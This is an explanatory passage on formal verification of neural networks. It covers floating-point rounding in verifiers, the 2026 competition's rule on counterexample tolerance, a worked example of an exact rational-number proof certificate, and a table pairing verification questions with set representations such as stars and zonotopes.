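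A verifier can keep its bounds valid in floating-point arithmetic by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes the bounds slightly wider. PyRAT's developers promise sound floating-point results on the CPU but not on the GPU, which PyRAT also used in 2026.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the specification's constraints by a small tolerance, which could make a true property count as false. For example, the small network satisfies the property y1 ≤ 1.00005, because its largest y1 on the input square is 1. But if the rules allowed inputs up to 0.0001 outside the square, the input (1.0001, 1) would give y1 = 1.0001 and count as a violation. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

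The 2026 rules therefore apply the tolerance only to the output. In the example, a tool could still submit the input (1, 1), whose output misses the forbidden region by 0.00005, and receive full points for a wrong answer. But the organisers would no longer penalise the tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the software that recomputes the outputs also rounds.

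A certificate could remove the need to trust a verifier's arithmetic. Gokavarapu's work on proof-carrying verification, from December 2025, uses certificates made of rational numbers, which a separate program can check without rounding. For the small network, the bound y1 ≤ 3/2 follows from three inequalities:

- h1 ≤ (z1 + 3)/4
- h2 ≤ (z2 + 3)/4
- x1 ≤ 1.

The certificate lists the weights 1, 1 and ½. The checker multiplies each inequality by its weight, adds them up and substitutes z1 + z2 = 2x1 − 2. The terms in x1 cancel, which leaves h1 + h2 ≤ 3/2. The checker must also confirm the neuron bounds −3 and 1 used in the first two inequalities. The verifier can use rounded arithmetic to find the weights, because the checker recomputes the sum exactly.

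Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, so the network's stored weights can be represented exactly. The certificate's length can be an obstacle, because branch and bound needs such a list for every case it closes, plus evidence that the cases cover the whole input set. The certificate also proves the property only for the network in exact arithmetic, so a separate bound must cover the rounding errors of the program that runs the network. The competition's organisers name proofs of this kind as a long-term goal, but they did not require them in 2026.

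### Which representation suits which question

The table lists common questions and the representations that have worked for them. The sizes are rough because the number of unstable neurons often matters more than the total.

| Question | Inputs | Network | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the exact output set? | Up to about 10 | Hundreds of neurons | Exact stars, or face lattices for very few inputs |
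| Which inputs violate the property? | Up to about 10 | Hundreds of neurons | Exact stars |
| Roughly where do the outputs lie? | Any number, if their ranges are small | Thousands of neurons or more | Zonotopes, or approximate stars for tighter bounds |
| Does one property hold? | Up to about 10 | Hundreds of neurons or more | Zonotopes or linear bounds, splitting the inputs |
| Does one property hold? | Dozens to thousands | Up to millions of parameters | Linear bounds, splitting the neurons |
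| How far apart are two similar networks? | Few, or many with small ranges | Matching layers | Zonotopes that track the difference |
| Does a controller stay safe over many steps? | Up to about 12 | Up to about 1,000 neurons | Zonotopes or linear bounds that stay linked to the state |
| How can training make a network easier to verify? | Any number | Image classifiers with millions of parameters | Boxes |
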